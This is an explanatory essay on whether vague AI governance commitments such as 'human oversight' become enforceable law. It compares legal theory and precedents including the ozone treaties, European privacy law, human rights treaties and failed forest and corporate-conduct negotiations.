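# Do vague shared commitments such as human oversight later become enforceable AI rules?

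## What it means for a vague commitment to become enforceable

In September 2026, 22 political leaders, most of them heads of state or government, signed a short statement on the most capable AI systems. It includes the sentence "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, does not define direction, oversight or control, and gives no court or regulator the job of defining them. Human oversight, roughly the requirement that people can watch, correct or stop an AI system, is now a common phrase in declarations, company principles and some laws. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about whether agreement on such a phrase eventually leads to enforceable rules or takes their place.

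### What a court could do with the sentence

A judge would first have to decide whether the commitment binds anyone. International courts decide this by looking at whether the signatories intended to be bound. In 2018 Bolivia argued before the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, that Chile was obliged to negotiate Bolivia's access to the Pacific. The Court held that the wording, the subject matter and the conditions of the negotiations must show that the parties meant to bind themselves. If the text doesn't specify whether it is binding, judges look at all the evidence.

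A 2025 United Nations report on non-binding agreements collects rulings of this kind. It was written for the International Law Commission, a body of jurists who help to codify international law. In one instructive case, the South China Sea arbitration between the Philippines and China, the tribunal closely examined the wording of a 2002 declaration by China and the Southeast Asian states. In the declaration, the states "reaffirm" duties they already had, say they "may explore" cooperation, and "agree" only to work towards a later code of conduct. They also twice "undertake" to do something, a word treaties use for real obligations, but the tribunal still found that the states had not meant to bind themselves on how to settle disputes.

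The sentence of September 2026 would probably not be binding either. It uses the strong verb "must", but its subject is AI, which cannot be a party to a treaty, and no state promises anything. The next sentence, that people must develop and use AI in line with international law, restates existing duties. The rest is a list of things the leaders "call for". They did leave out the usual line declaring a text non-binding. According to Fife's statement on the Commission's latest draft, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026), such a line would normally settle the matter. Without it, a court has to weigh together the other signs of whether the text is binding.

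Even if the text were found not to be binding, it could still have legal effects. Fife explains why the drafters wrote that such agreements create no rights or obligations "as such": an agreement of this kind can still help a court interpret a treaty, or have binding effects within one country's legal system. A judge might therefore use the sentence to interpret another text that is binding, but on any ordinary view she could not order anyone to obey the sentence itself.

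Even if a vague commitment were legally binding, a judge could enforce it only if she knew what conduct breaches it and someone had given her the power to decide. Lawyers treat these as two separate problems and use a different term for each.

### Soft law, vague words and standards

Soft law here means declarations, principles and codes that states or companies endorse without binding themselves legally. Hard law means statutes, regulations, treaties and judgments that legally bind the people or states they address. For example, neighbours who agree at a residents' meeting to keep the noise down at night have made soft law, while a city council by-law that sets a fine for noise is hard law.

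Scholars use the term "soft law" in different ways. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that some scholars distinguish sharply between binding and non-binding texts, some see a continuum, and others look at whether a text changes behaviour. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, apply the term more broadly, to insurers' requirements, laboratory procedures and the ethical conditions a researcher must meet before publishing. Their examples show that soft law can be enforced by non-legal means, as when a journal refuses to publish a scientist who ignores its conditions.

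Whether a text is binding is a separate question from whether its words are clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* (2002), scholars widely agree that borderline cases are what make a term vague. "Tall" is vague because no agreed line separates people who are plainly tall from people who plainly are not. An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. The encyclopedia's example is "child", which can mean someone's offspring at any age or only offspring who are still immature. A speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which she means, but the second meaning remains vague because nobody can identify the day on which a person stops being immature. A legislature that needs such a day has to pick one, such as the eighteenth birthday.

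The word "oversight" is both ambiguous and vague. The leaders who signed the September statement wanted to "strengthen oversight", apparently of the industry as a whole, and in the next paragraph they wanted AI itself under human oversight. A drafter could resolve that ambiguity in a clause, but the vagueness is harder to remove. For example, a bank might use a computer to recommend which loans to refuse. A clerk who reads every file before confirming a refusal is overseeing the computer, while nobody is overseeing it if the refusals go out unreviewed. A clerk who confirms three hundred an hour without opening the files is a borderline case, which a dictionary definition of "oversight" doesn't settle.

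Lawmakers can write a law as a rule or as a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, fixes in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as a ban on reckless driving, leaves that judgment until after the event, when typically a court makes it by looking at the road, the weather and the driver. Standards can therefore take account of circumstances that legislators did not foresee, but they leave drivers with some uncertainty about what is legal.

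A precise norm can be less strict than a vague one. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with an example from the legal philosopher Fred Schauer. If drivers normally go 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 below normal, a sign reading "drive slowly" brings them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 doesn't slow them at all.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

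In the same article, Abbott and colleagues propose measuring how legal an international commitment is along three dimensions, each a matter of degree.

Obligation is how far the parties have legally bound themselves. The strongest form is an unconditional duty, such as the treaty provision that an embassy's archives are inviolable at any time and in any place. Duties with escape clauses are weaker, as are duties to "endeavor" or "seek to promote". Texts whose signatories expressly deny any intention to be bound rank lowest.

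Precision is how fully the wording specifies what the parties must do. Rules are highly precise and standards are less so. The least precise phrases are so general that nobody can tell whether a given act complies.

Delegation is the extent to which the parties have given outsiders the power to interpret the commitment, apply it or add to it. Delegation is strong when a court can make binding decisions and weak when outsiders can only mediate. Without any delegation, each state usually decides for itself what its vague promise requires of it.

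A commitment can score high on one dimension and low on another. The table gives the article's own ratings for each text.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Competition rules in the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
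| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe (1975) | Low | High | Low |

The Vienna Convention is a binding treaty, but most of its substantive commitments are vague, little more than exhortation. The Helsinki Final Act is the reverse. Its signatories spelled out their promises in some detail but made sure that the document did not bind them, even specifying that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty. A two-value rating is crude, as the article acknowledges, and elsewhere it calls the Helsinki text only "moderately precise". The September 2026 sentence would rate low in all three columns.

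Legal obligation, precision and enforcement can vary independently in principle, but some combinations are more common than others. Non-binding texts almost never come with courts that have real power. Officials also treat vagueness as a sign that a commitment is not binding. Under a part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), an undertaking in very general terms, with no objective criteria for performance, is not normally an international agreement. Its example is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system". But intention remains the key factor under the regulation, which cites Articles 55 and 56 of the UN Charter. Those articles are binding, although they are about as general as treaty language gets. In them, members pledge to work for such things as higher living standards and respect for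 human rights.

### Four stages of hardening

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance and other results out of the three dimensions, so that researchers could ask whether more legal commitments work better. They also took no position on whether commitments tend to become more legal over time, and their examples vary. States followed the vague ozone convention of 1985 with a precise protocol two years later, and they turned parts of the aspirational Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a binding covenant. The whaling regime stayed about as legal as before, and exchange-rate commitments became less legal when governments gave up fixed rates.

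Tracing a phrase over time requires steps with identifiable dates. Hardening is the process in which a phrase passes through four such steps, which the example of the noisy neighbours can illustrate.

1. Someone names the phrase in a non-binding text. The residents' meeting agrees on "reasonable quiet" at night.
2. A lawmaker writes it into binding law. The city council passes a by-law that requires tenants to keep reasonable quiet at night.
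3. The phrase gets a test, meaning a stated procedure by which an outsider can decide whether someone has met the duty. The council adds that after eleven o'clock no music may be audible in another flat with the doors and windows shut. An inspector who knows neither neighbour can now check.
4. A court or regulator applies it against someone. A magistrate fines a tenant.

The second step changes obligation, the third changes precision, and the fourth depends on delegation, because somebody must have the power to impose the fine. The second step should also introduce a duty-holder, the person or organisation that must comply and answers for failing to. The duty-holder in the by-law is the tenant, but the sentence about AI has none.

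A phrase may skip the first step. The competition rules in the Treaty of Rome were binding from the start but mostly imprecise, and the European courts and the Community's regulations filled them in over the following decades. A phrase can also reach the third and fourth steps on the same day, when a judge works out a test while deciding a case. And it can stop at any step, which is easy to miss because writers on AI often treat the move into binding law as the final one. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, for instance, traces requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 back to ethics guidelines that an expert group drew up in 2019, and presents this as soft law becoming hard. In the four-step sequence, this is only the move from the first step to the second. For each case, the sections below give the date of every step the phrase reached.

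### Why negotiators choose vague words

Abbott and colleagues regard vague treaty language as generally a deliberate choice rather than bad drafting. Negotiators have at least three reasons to be vague.

One reason to keep a commitment vague is to get agreement. Governments can often agree on a word even when they could never agree on its definition. The signatories of the September statement include the leaders of Norway, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Singapore. If they had tried to define control, they would have had to choose between, for example, an operator with an off switch and a state that licenses every large model, and some of them might not have signed. States often use softer forms of commitment when they dispute the underlying norm and want to protect their freedom of action.

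Drafters also use vague language when they do not yet know enough to be specific. The Treaty of Rome prohibits price fixing by name because its drafters knew they wanted to stop it. They could not foresee every other scheme that firms might invent, so they added a general ban on agreements that distort competition and left the European Court to apply it. American legislators had done much the same in the Sherman Act, an antitrust law that bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade," and judges have been interpreting that phrase ever since.

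The third reason is to avoid being bound. American officials read vague undertakings this way by default, because under the Code of Federal Regulations such terms "most frequently" reflect an intent not to be bound. A document's title can serve the same purpose. According to a glossary from the UN's treaty office, quoted in the United Nations report, states often choose the word "declaration" deliberately to show that they are announcing aspirations, not taking on obligations. The office adds that some declarations are still binding, so each one has to be examined individually.

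The wording of a commitment isn't enough to establish why a government signed it, because the same phrase can serve all three purposes and two governments may sign it for different reasons. Vague wording can also limit a state's freedom to act, because it gives more discretion to any court with the power to interpret the text. At the 1998 Rome conference, which drew up the charter of the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted to give the new court as little discretion as possible, so it asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense".

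## The case that vague agreement leads to rules

Governments that choose a vague word because they cannot yet agree on a definition, or do not know enough to write one, may be able to define it later. People who expect vague commitments to become rules argue that a shared phrase brings governments together first, and that governments then work out the details as they gain experience. Much of this argument comes from three legal scholars and a political scientist, none of whom was writing about AI.

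### Agreement without shared reasons

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how people in a legal dispute reach decisions despite disagreeing about fundamental principles. They settle on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and go no deeper than the case requires. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein regards this as an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ to show each other respect.

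Suppose a hospital committee is deciding whether a nurse must be able to stop an automatic drug pump. One member worries about software faults. Another thinks no machine should make the final decision about a patient's body, however reliable it is. They can agree to require a stop button that afternoon, even if they would argue for years about which of them is right.

Unlike the committee, which has agreed on a practice, governments that endorse "human oversight" have agreed on a phrase and may have quite different practices in mind. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also covers this case, separating agreement on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on particular doctrines and practices. People need abstract agreements to make a constitution and particular ones to live under it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution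 has protected "the freedom of speech" since 1791 without defining it, and the Supreme Court did not decide until 1989 that the phrase covers burning the national flag in protest. On this model, "human oversight" could begin as an abstraction and gain a specific meaning case by case, provided that somebody has the power to decide the cases.

In international law, a vague agreement became binding rules without a constitutional court. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. In 1966 it adopted two binding covenants based on the declaration, and they came into force in 1976, 28 years after the declaration was adopted.

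Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. Some scholars worried mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms, and others about far more capable future systems, but the two groups could back the same policy for different reasons. Both had reason to want limits on military AI, for instance, or more care in publishing research that criminals could misuse. Stix and Maas recommended such agreements when the underlying dispute looks impossible to resolve and the practical problem is urgent. They also thought time was short, because public ideas about AI would soon become fixed and the political mood could turn against regulation.

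Stix and Maas's historical evidence includes the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists continued to agree broadly on concrete policy goals, built relationships with officials at home and colleagues in the Soviet Union, and helped make possible the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology specialists, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the specialists lost a chance to influence policy as a result.

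Stix and Maas concede that incompletely theorized agreements have three weaknesses. Such an agreement can be brittle, because nobody has worked out which future question will break it. It is also a stopgap, and adopting it too early may cut off a debate that would have led to a better policy. The third weakness matters most for declarations on AI. If the parties agree only on a broad principle, they get what Stix and Maas call a "worst-of-both-worlds" result, in which they have stopped discussing their differences and still have no policy. Stix and Maas give a certification scheme with named safety tests as an example of a useful agreement, and the statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development" as an example of a useless one. A bare commitment to human oversight is much closer to the second, so their paper supports the hopeful view only where governments go on to agree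 on something more concrete.

### Making a soft commitment first

In 2000 the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal asked why states so often choose soft commitments when hard ones have obvious advantages. Erdélyi and Goldsmith, summarising this literature, explain that hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences, and that states do not have to keep renegotiating. But a government that cannot easily back out later has good reason to fight over every clause. Soft commitments are easier to reach, take away less of a state's sovereignty, and help states with different interests and power to compromise. They may also attract poorer states, which could hesitate to join a precise treaty if they have too few inspectors to carry it out.

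Abbott and Snidal also saw soft law as a way to deal with uncertainty. For example, two governments negotiating over how fast an operator must be able to shut down an AI system might not know what a ten-second limit would cost their industries, and a binding limit might be ruinous. They could instead promise "timely" shutdown and publish operators' shutdown times each year. After a few years, both would know much better which limit they could accept.

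Abbott and Snidal call a commitment soft if it is weak in obligation, precision or delegation, so a binding treaty with vague duties counts as soft even though it is hard law in the usual sense. They expected a mix of hard and soft law that would vary with the issue and the states involved, because they thought harder law has advantages for states but also reduces their sovereignty. Their account therefore allows for soft law that never hardens, or that takes the place of rules, which is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's objection.

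Wallach and colleagues make a similar case for AI. They want soft law in place before any treaty, so that states can try out commitments before formalising them and negotiators have something to build on. They propose an international framework with five components, including a toolbox for certifying that organisations meet standards and an observatory to inform governments about AI's effects. Only one component, a body with limited powers to promote compliance with global standards, would need a treaty. They would prefer a treaty, but they think the other four are worth setting up even if none follows. They thought that two prominent initiatives, the Partnership on AI and the Global Partnership on AI, had done little more than voice support for international governance up to 2023.

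### When a precise rule becomes cheaper

Lawmakers also have an economic reason to put off being precise. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that a rule costs more to write because somebody has to do the research in advance, while a standard costs more to use because people need advice on what it requires and a judge has to work out the answer afterwards. The choice therefore depends heavily on how many cases the law will govern.

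Suppose a rule on overseeing loan software costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 per case to apply. At 30 cases, each costs 130 in total, and beyond that the rule is cheaper.

This does not show that lawmakers should start with a standard. If they knew a hundred cases were coming, they would save money by writing the rule at once. Starting with a standard makes sense if they can't tell how many cases there will be, or if the early cases make the rule easier to write. For example, the first ten judgments might reveal the common problems and cut the cost of drafting the rule from 100 to 40.

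| Number of cases | Rule from the start | Standard throughout | Standard for ten cases, then a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 130 | 130 | 110 |
| 100 | 200 | 410 | 180 |

The 180 in the last row is the sum of 10 for writing the standard, 40 for deciding ten cases under it, 40 for writing the rule and 90 for deciding the other ninety cases. If only ten cases arise, lawmakers never need the rule and save the expense of writing it. But over a hundred cases, starting with a standard is cheaper than starting with a rule only if the early judgments make the rule cheaper to write. If nobody learned anything from them and the rule still cost 100, the total would be 240, which is more than writing the rule from the start. That would still be much less than the 410 for keeping the standard, so lawmakers who began with one would have good reason to replace it.

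Banks and employers use software to make very large numbers of similar decisions, so a precise oversight rule for those decisions could soon save more than it cost to write. A standard may be better for an unusual system that a regulator will see only once. The figures don't account for the fact that a bank usually knows its own compliance costs better than the regulator does. Under a standard, the bank can exploit this by exaggerating how much a proper review would cost.

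Applying Kaplow's analysis to declarations raises a more basic difficulty. A standard in his analysis is already law, and judges decide cases under it. A declaration that no court enforces produces no judgments, so governments have to learn in some other way, such as from the yearly figures in the shutdown example.

### The ozone treaties

States did something like this with the ozone layer. In the early 1980s they were negotiating over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFC sprays, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Neither side gave way, but in March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which obliges its parties to take "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment from damage to the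 ozone layer. The parties also promised to cooperate on research and exchange information. The convention did not limit any chemical, but the conference asked the UN Environment Programme to continue work on a protocol that would set limits.

Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze the production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then required cuts of 20 per cent and, by the end of the 1990s, 50 per cent. It also set a freeze on three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these substances got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

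Ozone protection thus entered binding law in 1985, and by 1987 it had limits that anyone could check against a country's production and trade figures. The parties later applied the limits to a particular state, though their action was milder than a court judgment. In December 1995 they recorded that Russia would miss the 1996 deadline and made international aid conditional on Russia dealing with the problem.

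The ozone treaties are good evidence that a vague agreement can lead quickly to a precise one. They are weaker evidence that a vague phrase gains a precise meaning, because the negotiators in Montreal listed chemicals, dates and percentages without defining "appropriate measures". A similar AI agreement might list particular systems and what their operators must do, and leave "oversight" undefined.

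### From the OECD guidelines to the GDPR

In European privacy law, the original wording did survive. In September 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, adopted non-binding guidelines on personal data. One principle was that organisations should use such data only for the purposes they specified when collecting it, or for purposes "not incompatible" with those. The guidelines did not explain how to tell whether a new purpose was incompatible.

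The European Union put almost the same words into a directive in 1995. Member states had to write the requirement into national law and have an independent authority supervise it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, binds organisations directly and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. It also gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. It lists factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the one the data was collected for, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for the people concerned. European regulators had published a similar list in 2013.

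The phrase was tested in a Hungarian case involving Digi, an internet and television provider that copied customer data into a test database while fixing a fault and did not delete the copy afterwards. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000, in 2020. Two years later the EU's Court of Justice ruled that testing could be compatible with the purpose for which the data was originally collected, depending on the factors in the GDPR, but that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required. Regulators had enforced national versions of the phrase long before this case. Even so, EU legislation did not list these factors until 36 years after the guidelines, and a judge still has to weigh them.

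It is harder to say how much credit the guidelines deserve. Sweden had passed a data protection law in 1973, and West Germany and France had theirs before 1980, so the OECD was partly harmonising existing binding laws. The United States endorsed the same guidelines but had no general federal privacy law for private companies for decades afterwards. Europe had a commercial reason to go further, because differences between national laws were hindering trade. In 1989, for instance, the French data protection authority would not let Fiat send staff records from France to Italy until the Italian company had promised by contract to protect them.

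### Whether AI has the same advantages

Critics can answer that both precedents had unusually favourable conditions. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes were within reach. The EU could pass privacy laws that bound all its members, and it had a court to interpret them. Nobody has comparable authority over AI worldwide, and the companies and armies that want to use AI everywhere have no obvious substitute for it.

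One reply is that some of these conditions came after the vague agreement. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as the protocol negotiations made limits more likely. Substitutes for several major uses were still not on the market when governments signed in Montreal. Likewise, Italy and Greece had no data protection authority until the 1995 directive required one. On this account, early agreement persuades companies and governments to prepare for rules, which makes the rules easier to adopt.

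AI also shares some of the helpful conditions. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and the EU has the same lawmaking system for AI as for privacy. These conditions favor rules on developers more than rules on the many thousands of hospitals, banks and public offices that use AI, where much of the human oversight would have to happen.

Climate policy shows that the reply does not fully answer the objection. In 1992 governments followed the ozone model and signed a framework convention to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then gave industrialised countries numerical targets. But the United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country chooses its own target. Governments had a vague treaty, regular meetings and an agreed unit of measurement (tonnes), which human oversight lacks, but the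 cost of giving up fossil fuels still stopped most of them from accepting binding limits.

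## The case that vague agreement delays or replaces rules

The vague climate treaty of 1992 failed to produce binding limits, but that does not mean it prevented them. Other critics think vague agreements can themselves hinder rules. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), Floridi argues that governments have now issued so many declarations about AI that each new one may make binding rules less likely.

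### Floridi on normative inflation

Floridi has defended soft law for fields that change quickly, where a binding rule might come too early. He distinguishes iterative soft law, which gradually moves towards binding rules, from substitutive soft law, which takes their place. His examples of the iterative kind are the data protection frameworks that preceded the GDPR and the ethics principles behind the EU's AI Act. He considers international AI governance mostly substitutive. European data protection had a dominant regulator, a triggering event and a well-defined subject, and he thinks AI mostly lacks all three.

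He compares the growing number of declarations to inflation. If a central bank prints more money while the economy produces no more goods, each note buys less. Similarly, if governments issue more declarations without adding capacity to enforce them, each declaration has less influence on what people do. The first declaration on a subject can establish a consensus, and the second may reinforce it. By the tenth or twentieth, a new one mainly shows that governments are still only making declarations.

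Floridi gives three mechanisms for this loss of influence:

- **Attention fatigue.** When every summit is "historic", people stop listening. A hospital's lawyer might study the first declaration on human oversight and only skim the fifth.
- **Legitimacy leakage.** People who see powerful companies carry on as before come to regard the declarations as a show, and their distrust can spread to other institutions that govern technology.
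- **Incentive stagnation.** Signing is free and refusing looks bad, so governments and companies sign. But without a binding obligation, the same conduct pays as before, and they change very little.

Declarations also divert political effort from legislation. A campaign group that spends a year on an advisory panel has less time to lobby for a statute, and when it does lobby for one, a minister can answer that work on AI governance is already under way. People who don't follow the subject closely may reasonably assume that somebody is in charge, a false sense of protection that Floridi calls the "governance illusion".

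Floridi's main historical evidence is the internet industry's attempt to regulate itself between 2004 and 2019, through Facebook's codes of conduct, Google's advisory councils and many corporate ethics boards. He was an adviser to or member of all the initiatives he names, and he says none really changed what senior executives did. But this period ended with binding European laws, so it is better evidence of delay than of permanent replacement. Even the delay is uncertain, because the European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, while companies were still writing their codes.

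The dates weaken some of his other examples. He cites Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, as harms in countries that had adopted AI ethics principles. But both countries endorsed the OECD's AI principles in May 2019, years after their officials had set up these schemes, so the principles cannot have created a false sense of security when the schemes began. The Dutch case does support his preference for hard law, since the court that stopped SyRI in 2020 relied on a binding treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights.

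### Four indicators

Floridi proposes four indicators for judging a text while governments are still drafting it:

1. It has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date, or a review mechanism.
2. It says that it prepares the way for a binding text, and gives a timeline.
3. It assigns specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
4. It requires some monitoring or reporting.

The sentence "AI must remain under human oversight" has none of these features. A version with all four might read: "Each signatory's labour ministry will report by June 2028 how many employers let software dismiss staff without human review, and the signatories will meet in 2029 to revise this text and open negotiations on a treaty." This version still doesn't define human review, but the ministries would have to settle on some definition to count the employers.

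Floridi thinks a text with none of the four features is almost certainly a substitute for rules. Even a text with all four can produce no rules if governments lose interest. He finds that most of the prominent AI declarations fail.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights would also have failed on these indicators. It has no review clause, reporting duty or timeline for a treaty, and it addresses "every individual and every organ of society". Yet two binding covenants followed in 1966. The declaration had an advantage outside its own text, because the General Assembly used another part of the same resolution to ask for work on a covenant to continue as a priority. Anyone using the indicators should therefore also check what work the signatories have commissioned elsewhere.

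Floridi says he would be refuted by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. Such evidence would be hard to get. A researcher could check whether countries that signed more declarations passed AI laws sooner, but a government keen on regulation will probably do both, whether or not signing helps. The same difficulty makes Floridi's own claim hard to test, and he offers no measurement of the decline he describes.

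Floridi also considers the objection that AI governance is still young. The first nuclear explosions were in 1945, but states did not create the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1957 or conclude the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. He replies that AI changes within months or years, and that the governments and companies best placed to unite today's fragmented institutions gain the most from leaving them as they are.

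### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or similar statements for AI, many of them resembling the principles of medical ethics. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, published that year, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe duties to them, while a developer usually works for a company whose interests may differ from those of the people its software affects. Medicine also has a long professional history, tested methods for applying principles to cases, and regulators who can take away a doctor's licence.

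Mittelstadt warned against celebrating a consensus that might hide deep political and ethical disagreement. For example, a bank and a borrowers' association could both endorse human oversight of lending. The bank would endorse it because a clerk already confirms each refusal, and the association because it expects the clerk to reopen the file. They would discover their disagreement only when a borrower complained.

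His conclusion is weaker than Floridi's, because principles can be insufficient without doing harm. It is also compatible with the hopeful view, since medicine's vague principles became useful once professional bodies and courts could apply them. One of his proposals was to license developers of high-risk AI, which would give them a regulator comparable to a doctor's.

### Soft law as a weapon

So far, declarations have hindered rules mostly by accident, but governments can also use them to do so deliberately. The legal scholar Gregory Shaffer and the political scientist Mark Pollack criticised earlier researchers for treating hard and soft law only as alternatives or complements. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) points out that a state that dislikes a binding rule can promote a non-binding text to undermine it.

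Shaffer and Pollack expect this when states disagree sharply about who gains and who loses from a rule, and when several institutions overlap. The losers then have a reason to resist the rule and another institution where they can do so. If the conflict is mild, Shaffer and Pollack expect soft law to fill in hard law or prepare the way for it, as in the hopeful view.

Their main example is the dispute over genetically modified food. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limited how far the European Union could restrict such food without a scientific risk assessment. The EU therefore pressed the Codex Alimentarius, a body that sets international food standards, to adopt wording that recognised precaution and "other legitimate factors" besides scientific risk. It hoped WTO judges would then interpret the WTO's binding rules more leniently. The EU had mixed success.

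A government could do the same with human oversight. Suppose a treaty required a person to review every automated refusal of asylum. A government that found this too expensive might sponsor a declaration calling for "appropriate oversight throughout the system's life cycle", and later argue that the treaty requires no more than that. It could make that argument even if the declaration was not legally binding.

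But a non-binding text that states adopt to counter other rules may later become binding. The EU and its allies feared that WTO rules would threaten their support for film and other cultural industries, so they obtained a non-binding UNESCO declaration on cultural diversity in 2001. Four years later they turned it into a binding convention, although its procedure for settling disputes is only voluntary conciliation. Shaffer and Pollack do not think conflicts between sets of international rules are necessarily bad, since they can make judges in one field take account of law in another.

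### What happened after states ratified human rights treaties

Research on human rights law gives some statistical support to the idea that a government can promise something in order to avoid doing it. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) rated the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women's political representation. She then tested whether countries that had ratified the relevant treaties did better than expected, allowing for wars, population, wealth, democracy, the previous year's rating and other influences.

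Ratifying countries generally had better ratings than the rest. Once Hathaway controlled for other influences, however, she found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practices, and several whose ratification was associated with worse ones. Most of the worldwide treaties made no detectable difference. Countries that had ratified the Genocide Convention had worse ratings than expected, but this result was not statistically significant without controls for differences between individual countries. For the Torture Convention, ratings were significantly worse than expected only without those controls. Full democracies sometimes did better than expected after ratifying, though not on torture.

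Hathaway explains that a treaty both binds a government and lets it express a position. Where nobody checks compliance, governments get credit for the position alone. Ratifying requires little of them and may relieve the pressure to make burdensome changes. Floridi makes a very similar argument and cites her study as a parallel. But she inferred the relief of pressure from the pattern of ratings rather than measuring it. Her treaties were also binding, so they had already passed the second step of hardening and mostly lacked enforcement. A declaration requires even less of a government, so it is easier to sign for show but may be less effective at silencing critics.

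She was careful about cause and effect, because abusive governments may be more inclined to ratify, or monitors may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified. The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks made such points in a 2003 reply, *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties*. They objected that ratification is one moment in a longer process, so a state may start to change well before it ratifies or long after. Alvarez (2005) notes that their article also describes the many variables such a study must account for.

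The political scientist Christopher Fariss later argued in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) that human rights ratings hide real improvements because monitoring organisations have become stricter over time. Suppose the police in one country tortured 100 prisoners in 1985 and 60 in 2005, but monitors found 20 of the first group and 30 of the second. Recorded torture would have risen by half, although actual torture had fallen by 40 per cent. When Fariss corrected for the changing standard, he found that countries that had ratified treaties respected human rights more.

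Other researchers also found benefits, though often only under certain conditions. Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, concluded from statistics and case studies that ratifying human rights treaties improves practices on average, largely through the efforts of people inside the country. Neumayer, in *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?*, rarely found an effect that held everywhere, but improvement was typically more likely in more democratic countries. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, pointed to growing evidence that the treaties work best in stable democracies or where civil society is strong, and may fail where abuse is worst.

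Together, these studies undermine the general claim that unenforced promises make things worse. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that a promise helps mainly where somebody can use it against the government. A trade union with access to courts and newspapers could use a pledge on human oversight to put pressure on the government, while people in a country without independent courts or a free press would probably gain nothing from it.

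### Two treaties that governments never concluded

Countries did at least agree on human rights treaties, but they did not agree on one for forests. In 1990 the leaders of the G7, a group of rich industrial countries, called for a global forest convention by 1992. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused. They regarded their forests as national resources and objected that rich countries had cleared much of their own woodland and now wanted tropical forests to absorb carbon dioxide from their cars and factories. They also wanted more money and technology in return for conservation than the rich countries would promise.

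At the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992, governments settled for the Forest Principles, whose official title begins "Non-legally binding". The text calls for sustainable management but also affirms each state's sovereign right to use its forests according to its development needs. Governments agreed to keep the principles under assessment, so the text had a weak form of Floridi's first indicator. Further talks led to the UN Forum on Forests in 2000 and a second non-binding instrument in 2007, but no treaty. Some governments changed sides after 1992, with Malaysia coming to support a convention and the United States coming to oppose one.

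The UN's code of conduct for transnational corporations got less far. A working group began drafting it in 1977, after revelations that the American company ITT had tried to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. Developing countries wanted firm duties for companies, including a duty not to interfere in politics. Western governments wanted a voluntary code that would also oblige host countries to treat foreign companies fairly and compensate them under international law for nationalised property. The negotiators agreed on much of the text but never resolved these disagreements. During the debt crisis of the 1980s, many developing countries began to compete for foreign investment and lost interest in restricting it. The UN gave up on the code in 1992.

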